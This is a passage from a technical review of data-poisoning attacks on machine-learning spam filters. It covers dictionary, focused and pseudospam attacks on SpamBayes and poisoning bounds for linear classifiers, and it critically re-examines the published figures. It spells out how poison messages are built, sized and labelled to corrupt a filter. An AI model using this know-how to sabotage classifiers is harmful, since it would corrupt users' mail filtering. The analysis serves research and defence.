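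But the comparison changes both the size of the inbox and its proportion of spam, and these changes probably have opposite effects. The smaller inbox has only 500 ham messages, which helps the attacker. It also has three times as much spam as ham, which hurts the attacker, because 20 attack messages among 1,500 other spam messages make up 1.3 per cent of the spam, while 101 among 5,000 make up 2 per cent. The two effects could cancel out. Separating them would require varying the inbox size while holding the proportion of spam fixed, and the published graphs do not show that.

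Some of the other disagreements come from the treatment of unsure verdicts. The 2010 article gives a false positive rate of 10 per cent for the Aspell attack, while the dissertation gives 18 per cent. The lower figure probably counts only ham labelled spam, though the same article's table puts that at 12 per cent. The name "Usenet attack" also causes confusion because it is used for word lists of different lengths. The summary of Nelson's chapter says the attack misclassifies 19 per cent of ham, which is correct for the shorter list but looks like a revision of the 36 per cent from 2008.

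The last column of the table shows that, in the small inboxes, the clean filter labelled 80 per cent of spam as spam, while the poisoned filters labelled 98 to 100 per cent. The papers do not discuss this increase and call the effect on spam marginal. A dictionary attack makes the filter more likely to label any email as spam, including the attacker's own advertisements.

### How small is one per cent?

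The 2008 paper made the striking claim that an attacker needs only 1 per cent of the training messages. But the attack is large when measured in tokens. At 204 attack messages, or 2 per cent, the longer Usenet list adds 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail contains, and the Aspell list adds 7 times as many.

These ratios imply that the original messages averaged a little under 290 tokens, so a single Aspell message is as long as about 340 ordinary ones. At the 1 per cent share, the level used for the main results, the attack with the longer Usenet list already makes up about three quarters of all the tokens in the training set.

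Nelson and colleagues concede that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect, but argue that "the number of messages is a more visible feature".

The number of messages is what matters for the learning procedure, because one message raises a token's spam count by one whether it contains ten other words or 90,000.

The reply is much weaker as a claim about what a defender would notice. A hundred extra spam messages among 5,000 are easy to overlook, but any program that checks message length could easily catch a message with 90,000 different words. Nelson reports that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the ham messages in the TREC corpus exceed 25,000 tokens, which is at most three of the 39,399.

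In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wondered how big the attack messages had to be for so few of them to affect training, and suggested limiting the number of tokens the filter learns from each message.

Nelson points out that an attacker can get around limits of this kind by splitting the dictionary into pieces and sending more messages, but the attack then needs more than 1 per cent of the training messages. Suppose the filter ignores messages with more than 5,000 tokens. To get each of 90,000 words into 101 messages, the attacker must divide the list into 18 pieces and send 1,818 messages, which is 15 per cent of the training set. Even then the effect is a little weaker, because the extra messages increase the total amount of spam and each word occurs in a smaller fraction of it. The shorter Usenet list would need 505 messages, or just under 5 per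 cent.

If attack messages could be no longer than the average ordinary email, the longer list would take more than 31,000 messages, over three times the number in the original inbox. Splitting the list changes the number of messages but not the total number of tokens, so when message length is checked, the token count is a better measure of how much the attacker must send. The 1 per cent figure is accurate for a filter that accepts messages of any size for training, as SpamBayes did in these experiments.

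### Tests on other Bayesian filters

The idea of turning ordinary words into evidence of spam was four years old by then. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tested it on naive Bayes, a simpler method that also combines the evidence from individual words as if they were independent. They used the public Ling-spam corpus, which has 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, and a list of the 1,000 most common English words from a website for language learners. They inserted 102 words drawn at random from the list into each spam message, two in the subject line and the rest in the body.

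Precision, the fraction of messages labelled spam that really are spam, fell from 85 to 67 per cent when the classifier used every word, and from 94 to 84 per cent when it first discarded uninformative words. These figures imply that the share of legitimate mail blocked rose from about 3.6 to 9.8 per cent in the first case and from about 1.2 to 3.7 per cent in the second. The classifier also caught all of the spam, up from 99.6 per cent, so it became stricter overall, as in the 2010 SpamBayes figures.

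This supports the general mechanism on a different classifier and different mail, but it does not replicate the Berkeley result. Stern and colleagues padded every spam message, which makes the poison share about 17 per cent. They also chose common words, whose scores are hard to move. The attack still worked because every spam message contained 102 random draws from a list of 1,000 words, so each word appeared in roughly a tenth of all the spam. The Berkeley attack needs far fewer messages because each one contains its whole word list.

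In slides on ways to evade Bayesian filters, SpamAssassin (2004) listed the method as "an attack that does work" and cited the report by Stern and colleagues. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that opinion elsewhere was divided along commercial lines. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold filters of other kinds, claimed that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that it had little effect, and so did Paul Graham, who had made such filters popular.

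Graham-Cumming, the author of a Bayesian filter called POPFile, also ran an experiment with the opposite aim of getting spam delivered. He sent a naive Bayes filter spam messages whose bodies each contained only a different made-up eight-letter word. Each message increases the total amount of spam without adding to the count of any real spam word, so all the real spam words look rarer in spam than they are. SpamBayes has the same weakness in principle, since the scores of tokens that an attack omits drift towards ham.

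The drift is very slow. Graham-Cumming needed 341,700 one-word messages, a hundred for every real spam message, to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered, and the filter handled ham slightly better as a result. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", which is clearly right for his own attack. The dictionary attack published two years later needs a few thousand times fewer messages, so if it is impractical, the reason must be message size or the attacker's incentives.

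### Suspicious messages in real inboxes

Nelson's dissertation reproduces four messages his colleagues received that look like poisoning attempts. They are odd because they contain only padding and advertise nothing. Nelson writes of "strong evidence" that some such messages "may be attacks".

The earliest message, from October 2006, reads like scraps of text from web pages, with musical genres next to the standard labels of a blog. Two from July 2007 are strings of rare words such as "bladderwort", "chemisorb" and "asparagine". Nelson thinks training on any of these three would probably turn their rare words into spam tokens. The last, from April 2010, repeats a few common words, such as "clothes", "luncheon" and "purse". He suggests the repetition may be a way around a SpamAssassin rule against messages with too many different words. Such a message would do little to poison SpamBayes.

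Every word in the July 2007 messages, including the subject lines, begins with a, b, c or d, a pattern Nelson does not mention. The sender's program was evidently drawing words from the start of an alphabetical list. The messages could be one part of a dictionary attack whose other parts were sent elsewhere or later. They could equally have come from a crude bulk-mail program with a truncated word file.

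Nelson's examples could have explanations other than poisoning. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), the most common attack on Bayesian filters at the time was to add random dictionary words to spam so that it would evade the filter. Such a message would look just like Nelson's examples if a software fault had removed its advertisement, or if the advertisement was in an image that a text excerpt does not show. The dissertation does not indicate what the senders intended or whether any recipient's filter got worse.

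The July 2007 messages are also very short, each with 26 words in its body as printed. At that length, it would take about 350,000 messages to do what 101 messages with the longer Usenet list did in the experiments. Nelson says that nobody had seen such mail on the scale needed to poison a large commercial filter such as Gmail's or Hotmail's.

Mason, who had helped write the 2004 report, said in his post that the Berkeley attack was very similar to the one described there. He added that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Three of Nelson's four messages date from that period. Mason's statement is consistent with Nelson's examples if the messages were stray padding, or if attempts were too rare for a developer to notice.

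Stern and colleagues had already given a reason to expect few attempts. They compared the spammers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Poisoning many people's filters would take the joint effort of the most active spammers, yet any one of them who left the padding out would get more mail delivered than the rest. The Berkeley attack needs no joint effort against a single filter, but a spammer who poisons one still sees more of his own spam blocked at first, and if the victim eventually switches the filter off, every other spammer benefits as much as he does. Someone who only wants to disrupt a particular firm's mail does not face this problem, because blocking ham is the goal and there is only one filter to reach.

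## Targeted attacks: blocking one message or admitting one sender's spam

A company that wants to stop a rival's bid could use a dictionary attack on the client's filter, but this would probably fail, because a client who no longer trusts the filter will look through the spam folder and find the bid. The focused attack avoids this by using only words the attacker expects in the bid.

### How the focused attack works

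In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a malicious contractor has not seen its competitors' bids but can guess the company, product and staff names they will contain. If the bids follow a common template, the contractor also knows much of the standard wording. It sends the client a batch of messages containing these words, and the client trains the filter on them as spam. This raises the words' spam scores, so when a competitor's bid arrives, the filter counts many of its tokens as evidence of spam.

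The contractor must send the batch in time for the filter's last retraining before the bid arrives. If the firm trains one filter on everyone's mail, the contractor can send the batch to any employee, not just the person who will receive the bid.

The attacker can add an advertisement to the attack messages to give the reader a reason to mark them as spam, and padding to make the list of names less obvious, without weakening the attack.

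Nelson argues that a focused attack can be more effective than a dictionary attack because the attacker may know names and other strings that are common in the victim's mail but rare in English. This advantage applies to strings that a dictionary would miss, but words that are very common in the victim's mail are hard to influence with either attack. The name of a supplier who writes to the victim every day might therefore keep a ham-like score, while a new sender's name would not.

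### Modelling partial knowledge

Few attackers would know the exact wording of a bid, so in the Berkeley experiments the target is a real legitimate message and the attacker knows only some of its tokens.

In the 2008 experiments, the attacker guessed each token correctly with a fixed probability of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, so the number of correct guesses varied from one message to the next. With a probability of 0.3 and a message of 20 tokens, the attacker would guess six correctly on average, but could easily get four or eight. For the dissertation, Nelson removed this variation by giving the attacker a fixed percentage of the tokens in every target.

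Both designs give the attacker a random sample of the message's tokens, but a real attacker's guesses would not be random. The contractor would probably guess the company names, the trade terms and the most common English words, and miss incidental details such as a remark about a delayed flight. The names and trade terms are mostly rare and useful to guess, while the most common words are almost useless. Knowing 30 per cent of a bid could therefore help a real attacker more or less than a random 30 per cent did in the experiments. The percentages also do not show how hard it would be to learn that much about someone else's letter.

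### The 2008 results

Nelson and colleagues chose 20 ham messages at random from the TREC corpus as targets and attacked each one separately. The clean inbox held 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and the researchers ran five repetitions with newly sampled mail.

The filter's verdict changed on 60 per cent of the targets when the attacker used 300 attack messages and guessed 30 per cent of the tokens. The filter misclassified the target 32 per cent of the time when the attacker used 100 attack messages and guessed half the tokens. Both figures include unsure and spam verdicts.

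The paper describes the 300 attack messages as 16 per cent of the original training mail, but 300 is 6 per cent of 5,000, or 5.7 per cent of the training set once the attack messages are added. The 16 is probably a misprint for 6, because the paper's table of parameters lists attack sizes that start at 2 per cent and rise in steps of 2 percentage points, so 300 messages would be the third smallest attack.

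The paper's conclusion repeats the 60 per cent figure without the number of attack messages, directly after a dictionary attack result for a 1 per cent share. A reader could easily assume that both attacks used the same share, but this focused attack used almost six times as much. The introduction likewise gives no number of messages for its claim that a well-informed focused attack can keep the target out of the inbox 90 per cent of the time. The smallest focused attack in the paper was 2 per cent of the clean inbox, so the 2008 experiments did not test whether 1 per cent would be enough.

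### Ten messages against one target

The 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker's messages made up 1 per cent of an inbox of about 1,000, or about ten messages per attack. The table shows the average verdicts on the target over 35 attacks.

| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Target labelled ham | Target labelled unsure | Target labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
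| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

With 35 attacks, differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. An attacker who knows 30 per cent of the target message's tokens can usually change the verdict, though rarely to spam. The attacker needs to know much more than half of them to send the message to the spam folder most of the time.

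The difference between unsure and spam matters more in a targeted attack than in a dictionary attack. Hundreds of unsure messages burden the user, but a single extra one takes almost no effort to check. If the mail program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, the client reads the bid and the attack fails.

If messages marked unsure go to a separate folder, the outcome depends on how carefully the client checks that folder. According to the same article, a clean filter trained on an inbox of this size marks 18 per cent of spam and 2.5 per cent of ham as unsure. If half of 1,000 messages were spam, the folder would receive about 90 spam messages and 12 or 13 legitimate ones. A bid among them would be easy to overlook, but a client who was expecting it could find it. The contractor can count on success only in the cases in the last column of the table.

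The scoring formulas explain why partial knowledge so often leads to an unsure verdict. Suppose the inbox holds 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the target has 100 usable tokens, each seen in two ham messages and no spam. An attack with 101 messages raises the listed tokens from 0.167 to 0.976 and leaves the others at 0.167. The message score depends on how many tokens are on the list:

| Tokens on the attacker's list | Message score | Verdict |
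|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0.00 | Ham |
| 30 of 100 | 0.50 | Unsure |
| 50 of 100 | 0.91 | Spam |
| 90 of 100 | 1.00 | Spam |

When the list has 30 of the tokens, the message contains strong evidence for both verdicts. The 70 ham-like tokens reduce S to 0.007, and the 30 spam-like tokens reduce H to 0.011, so the score is in the middle. Real messages also contain common words, whose scores change less, which is probably one reason the real attacks needed more of the target's tokens to get a spam verdict.

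Even when the attacker knew all the tokens, the filter labelled 14 per cent of the targets unsure rather than spam. Barreno and colleagues do not discuss why. Ten attack messages may be too few to change the scores of more common words. Header tokens that the attacker could not imitate, such as a familiar sender's address, may also have protected some targets.

### What knowledge is worth

Barreno and colleagues also tested dictionary attacks with the same inbox size and poison share as the targeted attacks, so the results are directly comparable. A targeted attacker who knew half the tokens in a message got it labelled spam 23 per cent of the time. The Usenet dictionary attack, which used no knowledge of any particular message, got 24 per cent of all ham labelled spam. A targeted attacker who knew every token in the message succeeded 86 per cent of the time, while a simulated dictionary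 attack containing every possible token got 83 per cent of ham labelled spam.

The two attacks match at the top, as the theory predicts, because both list every token in the target. Knowing the target lets the attacker send a much shorter message and do less damage to the victim's other mail.

The match is less close in the middle. The Usenet attack left 47 per cent of ham in the inbox, whereas the half-informed focused attack left only 5.8 per cent of its targets there. This is probably because the focused attacker always knew half the message. A fixed word list covers some messages almost completely and others poorly, so its results vary more. The comparison is also rough because the dictionary figures are averages over all the test ham, while the focused figures come from 35 chosen targets.

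Nelson made the focused attack messages about the same size as ordinary messages in the corpus. When they make up 1 per cent of the training messages, they therefore contribute about 1 per cent of the tokens, whereas the same share of dictionary attack messages using the longer Usenet list contributes about three quarters. Mason's suggested limit on tokens per message would hamper the dictionary attack but would not affect the focused one.

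### Why the later results are stronger

Nelson's dissertation reports a much more powerful focused attack than the 2008 paper does. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages with half the target's tokens made the filter classify the target as spam or unsure more than 90 per cent of the time. In the 2008 paper, almost the same number of attack messages, also with half the tokens, succeeded 32 per cent of the time in an inbox half the size. A larger inbox should make the attack harder, since the attack messages are a smaller share of the spam and must outweigh more occurrences of the target's words in ham.

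Nelson describes two changes to the design and considers the new results more accurate. The attacker now knows a fixed percentage of the tokens, and every target has more than 100 tokens. He again used 20 targets and attacked each once in each of ten rounds of cross-validation, for 200 trials.

The fixed percentage probably accounts for little of the increase. When an attacker has a one-half chance of guessing each of 100 tokens correctly, the number of correct guesses is nearly always between 40 and 60. Message length seems a better explanation. A short message consists mainly of header lines and common words, which the attack doesn't affect much. A longer one contains more names and unusual words. If many of the 2008 targets were short, they would have lowered the average considerably. But Nelson did not test the two changes separately, so this is a guess.

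The later figures are probably more accurate for a bid written in the body of the message. If the bid is an attached file with a two-line covering note, the filter has mostly the header and the note to classify, so the 2008 figures may be the better guide.

The later publications also contain inconsistencies. Nelson reports that an attacker who knew half the tokens changed the verdict on every target, and that three quarters of the targets were classified as spam. He does not give the number of attack messages for this result, but it was presumably more than 101, since 101 messages had changed the verdict on just over 90 per cent of targets. In his summary, he claims that knowing only 30 per cent of the tokens changes the verdict "virtually 100%" of the time, but the figure in the table of ten-message attacks, which also appears in the dissertation, is 70 per cent.

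The Barreno article reports two differing results for the focused attack. One graph shows attacks on a 5,000-message inbox in which the attacker guesses each token with a probability of one half, and the article describes their effect as comparable to that of the Usenet dictionary. A table of ten-message attacks shows 94 per cent of targets misclassified with half the tokens known. The article does not explain the difference. A success rate for the focused attack therefore means little without the number of attack messages, the size of the inbox and the length of the target.

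### Changes in individual tokens

Nelson and colleagues plotted the tokens of three target messages to show how the attack works inside a message. After the attack, the filter labelled one spam and another unsure, but still labelled the third ham.

Each point in a plot is one token, with its score before the attack on the horizontal axis and its score afterwards on the vertical axis. Tokens on the diagonal line kept the same score, those above it became more spam-like, and those below it became more ham-like. Crosses mark the tokens that the attacker included, and circles mark the rest. Histograms along the edges show the distribution of all token scores before and after the attack.

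The crosses are typically well above the line and the circles only slightly below it, which is why an attacker can succeed with incomplete knowledge. A token the attacker missed can still keep the target message from being blocked if its score was already low, because the attack leaves it low.

The plots are more direct evidence for the mechanism than the verdicts, because they show the scores the attack is supposed to change. But they cover only three messages, which the researchers selected as representative, so they cannot show how often targets have enough ham-like tokens to survive.

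Nelson points out that the small decreases extend to every token the attack omits. In principle this makes the filter slightly more lenient towards unrelated spam, but with a 1 per cent share the change is too small to matter.

### The pseudospam attack

The attacks so far block legitimate mail, but spammers usually want their own mail delivered. The Berkeley group added an attack for this purpose in *Misleading Learners*. The dissertation calls it the pseudospam attack and classifies it as a targeted integrity attack.

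A pseudospam message has a harmless body and the header of a real spam message. The attacker can take the body from a newspaper, a journal, a book or a collection of legitimate email. The message advertises nothing, so the user may leave it in the inbox, and the filter then trains on it as ham. After training on enough of these messages, the filter treats the spammer's header tokens as evidence of ham. The spammer's later advertisements with similar headers are then more likely to get through.

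Limited control over headers hinders the focused attacker, but it does not matter in an attack meant to admit one sender's spam, because the headers that the filter should learn to treat as legitimate are the spammer's own.

A header token that has occurred in one spam message and no ham has a score of 0.75. If it then occurs in 101 messages trained as ham, in an inbox that started with 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, its score falls to 0.015. That is strong evidence of ham, but the advertisement's body still contains spam-like words. Ten header tokens with a score of 0.015 and ten body tokens with a score of 0.98 would give a message score of about 0.5, which the filter classifies as unsure. To be classified as ham, an advertisement would need less spam-like text or more low-scoring header tokens.

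The attack works only if the attacker's messages are labeled as ham. Nelson sees no reason to expect users to give every message that label. If they did, the attacker could send the advertisement's own words, which would amount to a focused attack with complete knowledge of the target. He relies instead on users who do not find a harmless message from a stranger offensive enough to mark as spam, or who fail to correct the filter's mistakes before it retrains. He concedes that this motivation is "less compelling" than the one for the other attacks.

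### Pseudospam results

For the experiment, Nelson picked the header of one spam message at random and combined it with the bodies of many ham messages. He kept each ham message's values for header fields that affect how software reads the body. The clean inbox again held 10,000 messages, half of them spam.

Without an attack, SpamBayes let through about 10 per cent of the attacker's spam, counting messages it marked unsure. With what Nelson describes as "a few hundred attack emails (1% of the training set)", it let through more than 80 per cent. When attack emails made up a larger share of the training set, though still less than 10 per cent, it let through almost 90 per cent. Nelson's two descriptions of the smaller attack do not agree, since 1 per cent of the training set is 101 messages and a few hundred would be at least 2 or 3 per cent.

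Nelson writes in his introduction to the attacks that the victim will "see" almost 90 per cent of the attacker's spam, but according to his summary this includes messages labelled unsure. He plots messages labelled ham separately in his graph but gives no figures for them in the text. If the victim's mail program puts unsure messages in their own folder, fewer than 90 per cent would reach the inbox. Counting unsure verdicts as successes also makes the focused attack appear to block a larger share of messages.

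The attack had little effect on other mail. Other spammers' messages generally have different headers, so the filter still caught them. Nelson notes that legitimate messages may even score lower than before, because the attack adds more ordinary text to the ham in the training set.

He also tested what happens when the user isn't fooled and marks the attack messages as spam. As the number of attack messages grew, the filter missed more ordinary spam, up to nearly 15 per cent. This figure is not comparable with the 90 per cent for attack messages marked as ham, because it measures other people's spam rather than the attacker's own. The attack had little effect on ordinary ham.

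The caption of the graph for the spam label contains an error. It first describes the effect of messages "trained as spam", but its last sentence says that, surprisingly, training them "as ham" causes more ordinary spam to be misclassified. That sentence should read "as spam", because in the text the user labels the messages in this experiment as spam, and the text reports elsewhere that the ham label leaves other spam correctly classified. The caption also describes the solid line as the share of spam labelled unsure, while the text gives the 15 per cent as the share labelled unsure or ham. The graph for the ham label has no such conflict with its text.

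The ham's safety is easier to explain than the effect on the spam. Suppose 1,111 attack messages, each with a different legitimate body, are added to the training set as spam and make up 10 per cent of it. A word that occurs in 5 per cent of ham and in no earlier spam will occur in about 5 per cent of these messages, or 56. Its score rises only to about 0.15, so it still counts as evidence of ham. If all 1,111 messages contained the word, as in a dictionary or focused attack, its score would rise to 0.78.

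The increase in missed spam may come partly from the kind of dilution Graham-Cumming produced with one-word messages. But the spam score of a word found in 10 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of ham would fall only from 0.91 to 0.89. The harmless words in the attack messages would also become slightly more spam-like, which should help the filter catch spam. Nelson calls the result surprising and offers no explanation.

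The effect on the spammer's own header also depends on the user's label. The header token whose score fell to 0.015 under the ham label would rise to 0.995 if all 101 messages entered training as spam. If the user marked half of them as spam, the score would be near 0.5 and the filter would ignore the token. Nelson tested only batches with a single label, but by this calculation the attack works only if the user overlooks most of the messages.

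### The three attacks compared

The table compares the attacks on what matters most to attackers and filter owners. All success rates come from inboxes of 10,000 messages and count unsure verdicts as errors.

| | Dictionary | Focused | Pseudospam | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | The victim's language | Much of the target's wording | The spammer's own headers and some harmless text | Measured for the focused attack, and in part for the dictionary attack |
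| Message size | 25,000 to 98,568 words | Ordinary | Ordinary | Fixed by the design of the experiments |
| Poison share and effect | 1%: 37% of ham misclassified with the longer Usenet list | 1%: over 90% of targets misclassified with half the tokens known | 1%, or a few hundred messages: over 80% of the attacker's spam let through | Measured |
| Harm to other mail | Severe for ham in general | Probably slight | Slight | Measured for the dictionary and pseudospam attacks, argued for the focused attack |
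| Visibility to the victim | High | Low, unless the victim expects the target | Moderate | Argued |
| Label required | Spam | Spam | Ham | Assumed, though the pseudospam experiment tried both labels |

The best-tested difference is how much the attacker's knowledge helps. The group varied how much of the target the focused attacker knew, and compared an English dictionary with word lists from Usenet. It did not vary the pseudospam attacker's knowledge, for instance by letting the spammer's headers change between the attack and the later campaign. Such a change could be a serious problem for a spammer who sends mail from many machines.

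The success rates in the table measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. The dictionary figure is the share of all legitimate mail that the filter misclassifies. The focused figure is the chance that the filter misclassifies one long message, so a focused attack with a success rate above 90 per cent may cause only one error. The pseudospam figure covers only mail with a particular header.

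It is plausible that the focused attack causes few errors beyond its targets, but the group did not measure this, and the published results cover only the targets. Some harm to the rest of the inbox seems likely in the bid example, since the client's own staff will probably write to each other about the competing companies and use the same names. Indirect evidence suggests that the damage is limited. RONI, a defence that drops training messages if they make a test filter worse, misses most focused attack messages because the harm falls mainly on a message that has not arrived yet.

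No experiment included users, so the row on visibility is based only on argument. Under a dictionary attack, the victim finds ordinary letters in the spam folder within days. A focused attack is harder to notice, but how much harder depends on the target. A client who asked four companies for bids and received three may call the fourth, but a shop owner who never sees a new customer's order has no reason to look for it. In this respect, Nelson's example of a business sabotaging a competitor's orders is more worrying than the bid example.

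The attack messages may look odd. A client who opens ten advertisements that all name the same company's products and staff might wonder why, and padding would only partly hide the pattern. Pseudospam messages must be visible to the user, who has to accept them or at least leave them alone. A hundred newspaper articles from an unknown sender would puzzle many people, though each one alone is easy to ignore.

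Getting the attack messages labelled as spam may be the hardest requirement to meet. Focused attack messages consist largely of words from legitimate mail, so the victim's filter could well classify them as ham. If the filter trained on that label uncorrected, it would learn that the words in the bid are even more typical of ham, and the attack would help the rival. Nelson and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the messages always enter training as spam. In practice, the attacker would need a user who corrects the filter's mistakes, or enough advertising in each message for the filter to classify it as spam. The pseudospam attacker needs a careless user, unless the attacker can also supply the ham labels, for example by reporting the messages as "not spam" from many accounts.

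## Other classifiers: how far a small poison share moves the boundary

SpamBayes misclassified more than a third of ham when attack messages made up 1 per cent of its training mail. Part of that loss might be unavoidable for any filter that learns from poisoned mail, and part might come from how SpamBayes learns.

### What no learner can guarantee

Michael Kearns and Ming Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988), studied a learner that gets most of its examples from an honest source and the rest from an adversary, who can choose any example and any label. They proved that, for all but trivial learning problems, no learner can guarantee an error rate below e if the adversary's share of the examples is e/(1 + e) or more.

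For example, suppose a filter's training set has 10,000 honest messages, 101 of which are copies of one newsletter, and nothing in the text shows whether the user wants it. The attacker adds 101 more copies with the opposite label. The training set now has 101 copies labelled ham and 101 labelled spam, and it would be the same if the user's preference were reversed. Whichever label the filter gives the newsletter, it is wrong for one of the two possible users and misclassifies 1.01 per cent of that user's honest mail. The attacker's share is 101 in 10,101, or 1 per cent, which is e/(1 + e) for e = 0.0101.

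A poison share of 1 per cent therefore rules out only guarantees that error will stay below about 1 per cent. In an inbox that was half ham, the ham that SpamBayes misclassified under the dictionary attack made up about 18 per cent of all the mail, so most of that damage must come from the filter's own method.

The theorem also assumes a stronger attacker than the one in the Berkeley experiments, because its proof requires poison with both spam and ham labels. If poison can only be labeled spam, a learner designed for that restriction can rely on every ham label and still classify the newsletter as ham.

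In principle, a learner can stay close to the limit by choosing, from a fixed set of rules, the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training mail. If some rule in the set classifies every honest message correctly, it makes at most 101 mistakes on the poisoned set. The chosen rule makes no more mistakes than that, so it misclassifies at most 101 of the 10,000 honest messages. With enough training mail, its error rate on future messages will be similar.

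SpamBayes scores each token separately and never checks how many training messages the finished filter gets wrong. Other practical learners are designed to fit the training labels, but finding the rule with the fewest mistakes takes too much computation in general, even for simple kinds of rule. So they minimise a substitute that is easier to compute, under which some poison messages each count for much more than one mistake.

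### How poison moves a linear boundary

A linear classifier multiplies the value of each feature in a message by a weight and adds up the results. It blocks the message if the total is high enough. With two features, the decision boundary is a straight line. Logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM) are the standard ways to learn the weights, and both fit all the weights together.

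Logistic regression converts a message's total z into a probability of spam, m = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training minimises a loss that is large for confident mistakes, plus a penalty λ‖β‖² that discourages large weights. At the minimum, the weights β satisfy

Σ (y − m) · x = 2λβ

where x is the list of a message's feature values, y is 1 for spam and 0 for ham, and the sum runs over all training messages. Each message pulls on the weights with a force equal to its error, y − m, times its features. A message that the filter already classifies confidently and correctly has almost no pull. The SVM's loss has a similar effect, except that a message safely on the correct side has no pull at all and every other message pulls at full strength.

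Suppose the two features are the amounts of sales language and trade jargon in a message, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The average ham message is at (0.1, 0.3) and the average spam message is at (0.3, 0.1). Training on clean mail gives sales language a weight of 6 and jargon a weight of −6, so the filter blocks messages with more sales language than jargon. The average ham message has a weighted total of −1.2 and a spam probability of 0.23.

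An attacker who sends ordinary spam achieves little, because the filter already classifies it as spam. A message at (0, 1), all jargon and no sales language, has a total of −6. If it is added to the training set with a spam label, its error is almost 1, and it pulls the jargon weight up with a force of almost 1. An average ham message pulls that weight down with a force of 0.07, so it takes about 14 ham messages to balance one attack message. If enough attack messages raise the jargon weight from −6 to −1.5 and the other weight stays the same, the average ham message has a total of 0.15 and is on the spam side of the line.

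The best attack messages are therefore the permitted ones with the strongest pull in a harmful direction. They are hard to find because the pull changes as the filter learns. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write the attacker's task as a problem with two levels:

maximise over P: L(D, β̂)

where β̂ minimises L(D ∪ P, β) + λ‖β‖²

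D is the clean training data, P is the poison, and L is the loss. The defender trains on both D and P at the lower level, while the attacker chooses P at the upper level to maximize the loss of the resulting weights on D.

Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov introduced this kind of attack for SVMs in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). According to Costa and colleagues, the method calculates how a small change to an attack point would alter the trained SVM, moves the point in the direction that increases error on separate validation data, and repeats.

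The formula for the pull also gives the amount of poison that would make a logistic filter useless. For example, the clean mail could be 1,000 ham and 1,000 spam messages with the averages above. When all the weights are 0, every message has a spam probability of 0.5, and the clean mail pulls the two weights with a total force of (100, −100). A pair of attack messages, one at (0, 1) labelled spam and one at (1, 0) labelled ham, pulls with a force of (−0.5, 0.5). With 200 pairs, or 400 attack messages, the forces cancel and training leaves both weights at 0. The number of attack messages is then 20 per cent of the number of clean ones.

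The 20 per cent is the distance between the ham and spam averages divided by the distance between the two attack points. If the averages were ten times closer together, at (0.01, 0.03) and (0.03, 0.01), 40 attack messages would be enough. In the original example, an attacker whose messages all enter the training data as spam would need 2,000 to cancel both weights, though fewer might block much of the ham.

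Fitting a linear filter's weights together should make it much less vulnerable to the dictionary attack. Suppose the features record which words occur, and an attack message with 90,000 words starts with a total score of −50. Raising each word's weight by 0.0006 brings the score to 4. The filter then gives the message a spam probability of 0.98, and the message has little further effect on the weights. An ordinary message with 200 of those words gains only 0.12. A focused attack message is about as long as its target and shares many of its words, so weight changes that lead the filter to classify the attack message as spam would also affect the target. This follows from the formula, but Costa and colleagues did not test either kind of word list.

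### Why spam data are easy to poison

The same attack can ruin a linear classifier on one dataset and barely affect it on another. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four of the best known attacks on several datasets and reported the most damaging result for each. The attacker knew the learning method, the clean training data and the test data, and added 3 attack examples for every 100 clean ones, a poison share of 2.9 per cent.

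The table gives their results for a linear SVM. The MNIST datasets consist of pairs of handwritten digits, Adult of census records, and Dogfish of photographs of dogs and fish. Enron is a collection of spam and ham that other researchers compiled in 2006.

| Data | Error before poisoning | Rise in error, percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
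| MNIST 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Results for logistic regression were much the same: its error rose by 33.1 points on Enron and 1.8 on the digits 1 and 7. By the Kearns–Li theorem, no learner can guarantee an error below 3 per cent when there are three attack examples for every hundred clean ones. After poisoning, the SVM's error was close to that limit on the digits, at 3.0 per cent on 6 and 9 and 3.6 per cent on 1 and 7, but on Enron it was more than ten times the limit.

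The last two columns use three quantities that Suya and colleagues measured by projecting each example onto the direction of the clean classifier's weights, which gives it a single score. Separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores, and spread is the standard deviation of scores within the classes. Room is the difference between the highest and lowest scores a permitted attack example can have.

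They analysed a model with one feature to explain why these matter. Ham and spam each follow a bell curve with the same spread σ, and poison can lie anywhere between −u and u. The classifier chooses a threshold and which side of it to call spam. They proved that, under mild conditions, the best attack puts all its poison at −u and u, with the wrong labels. The poison either shifts the threshold or, if it is strong enough, makes the classifier swap which side it calls spam.

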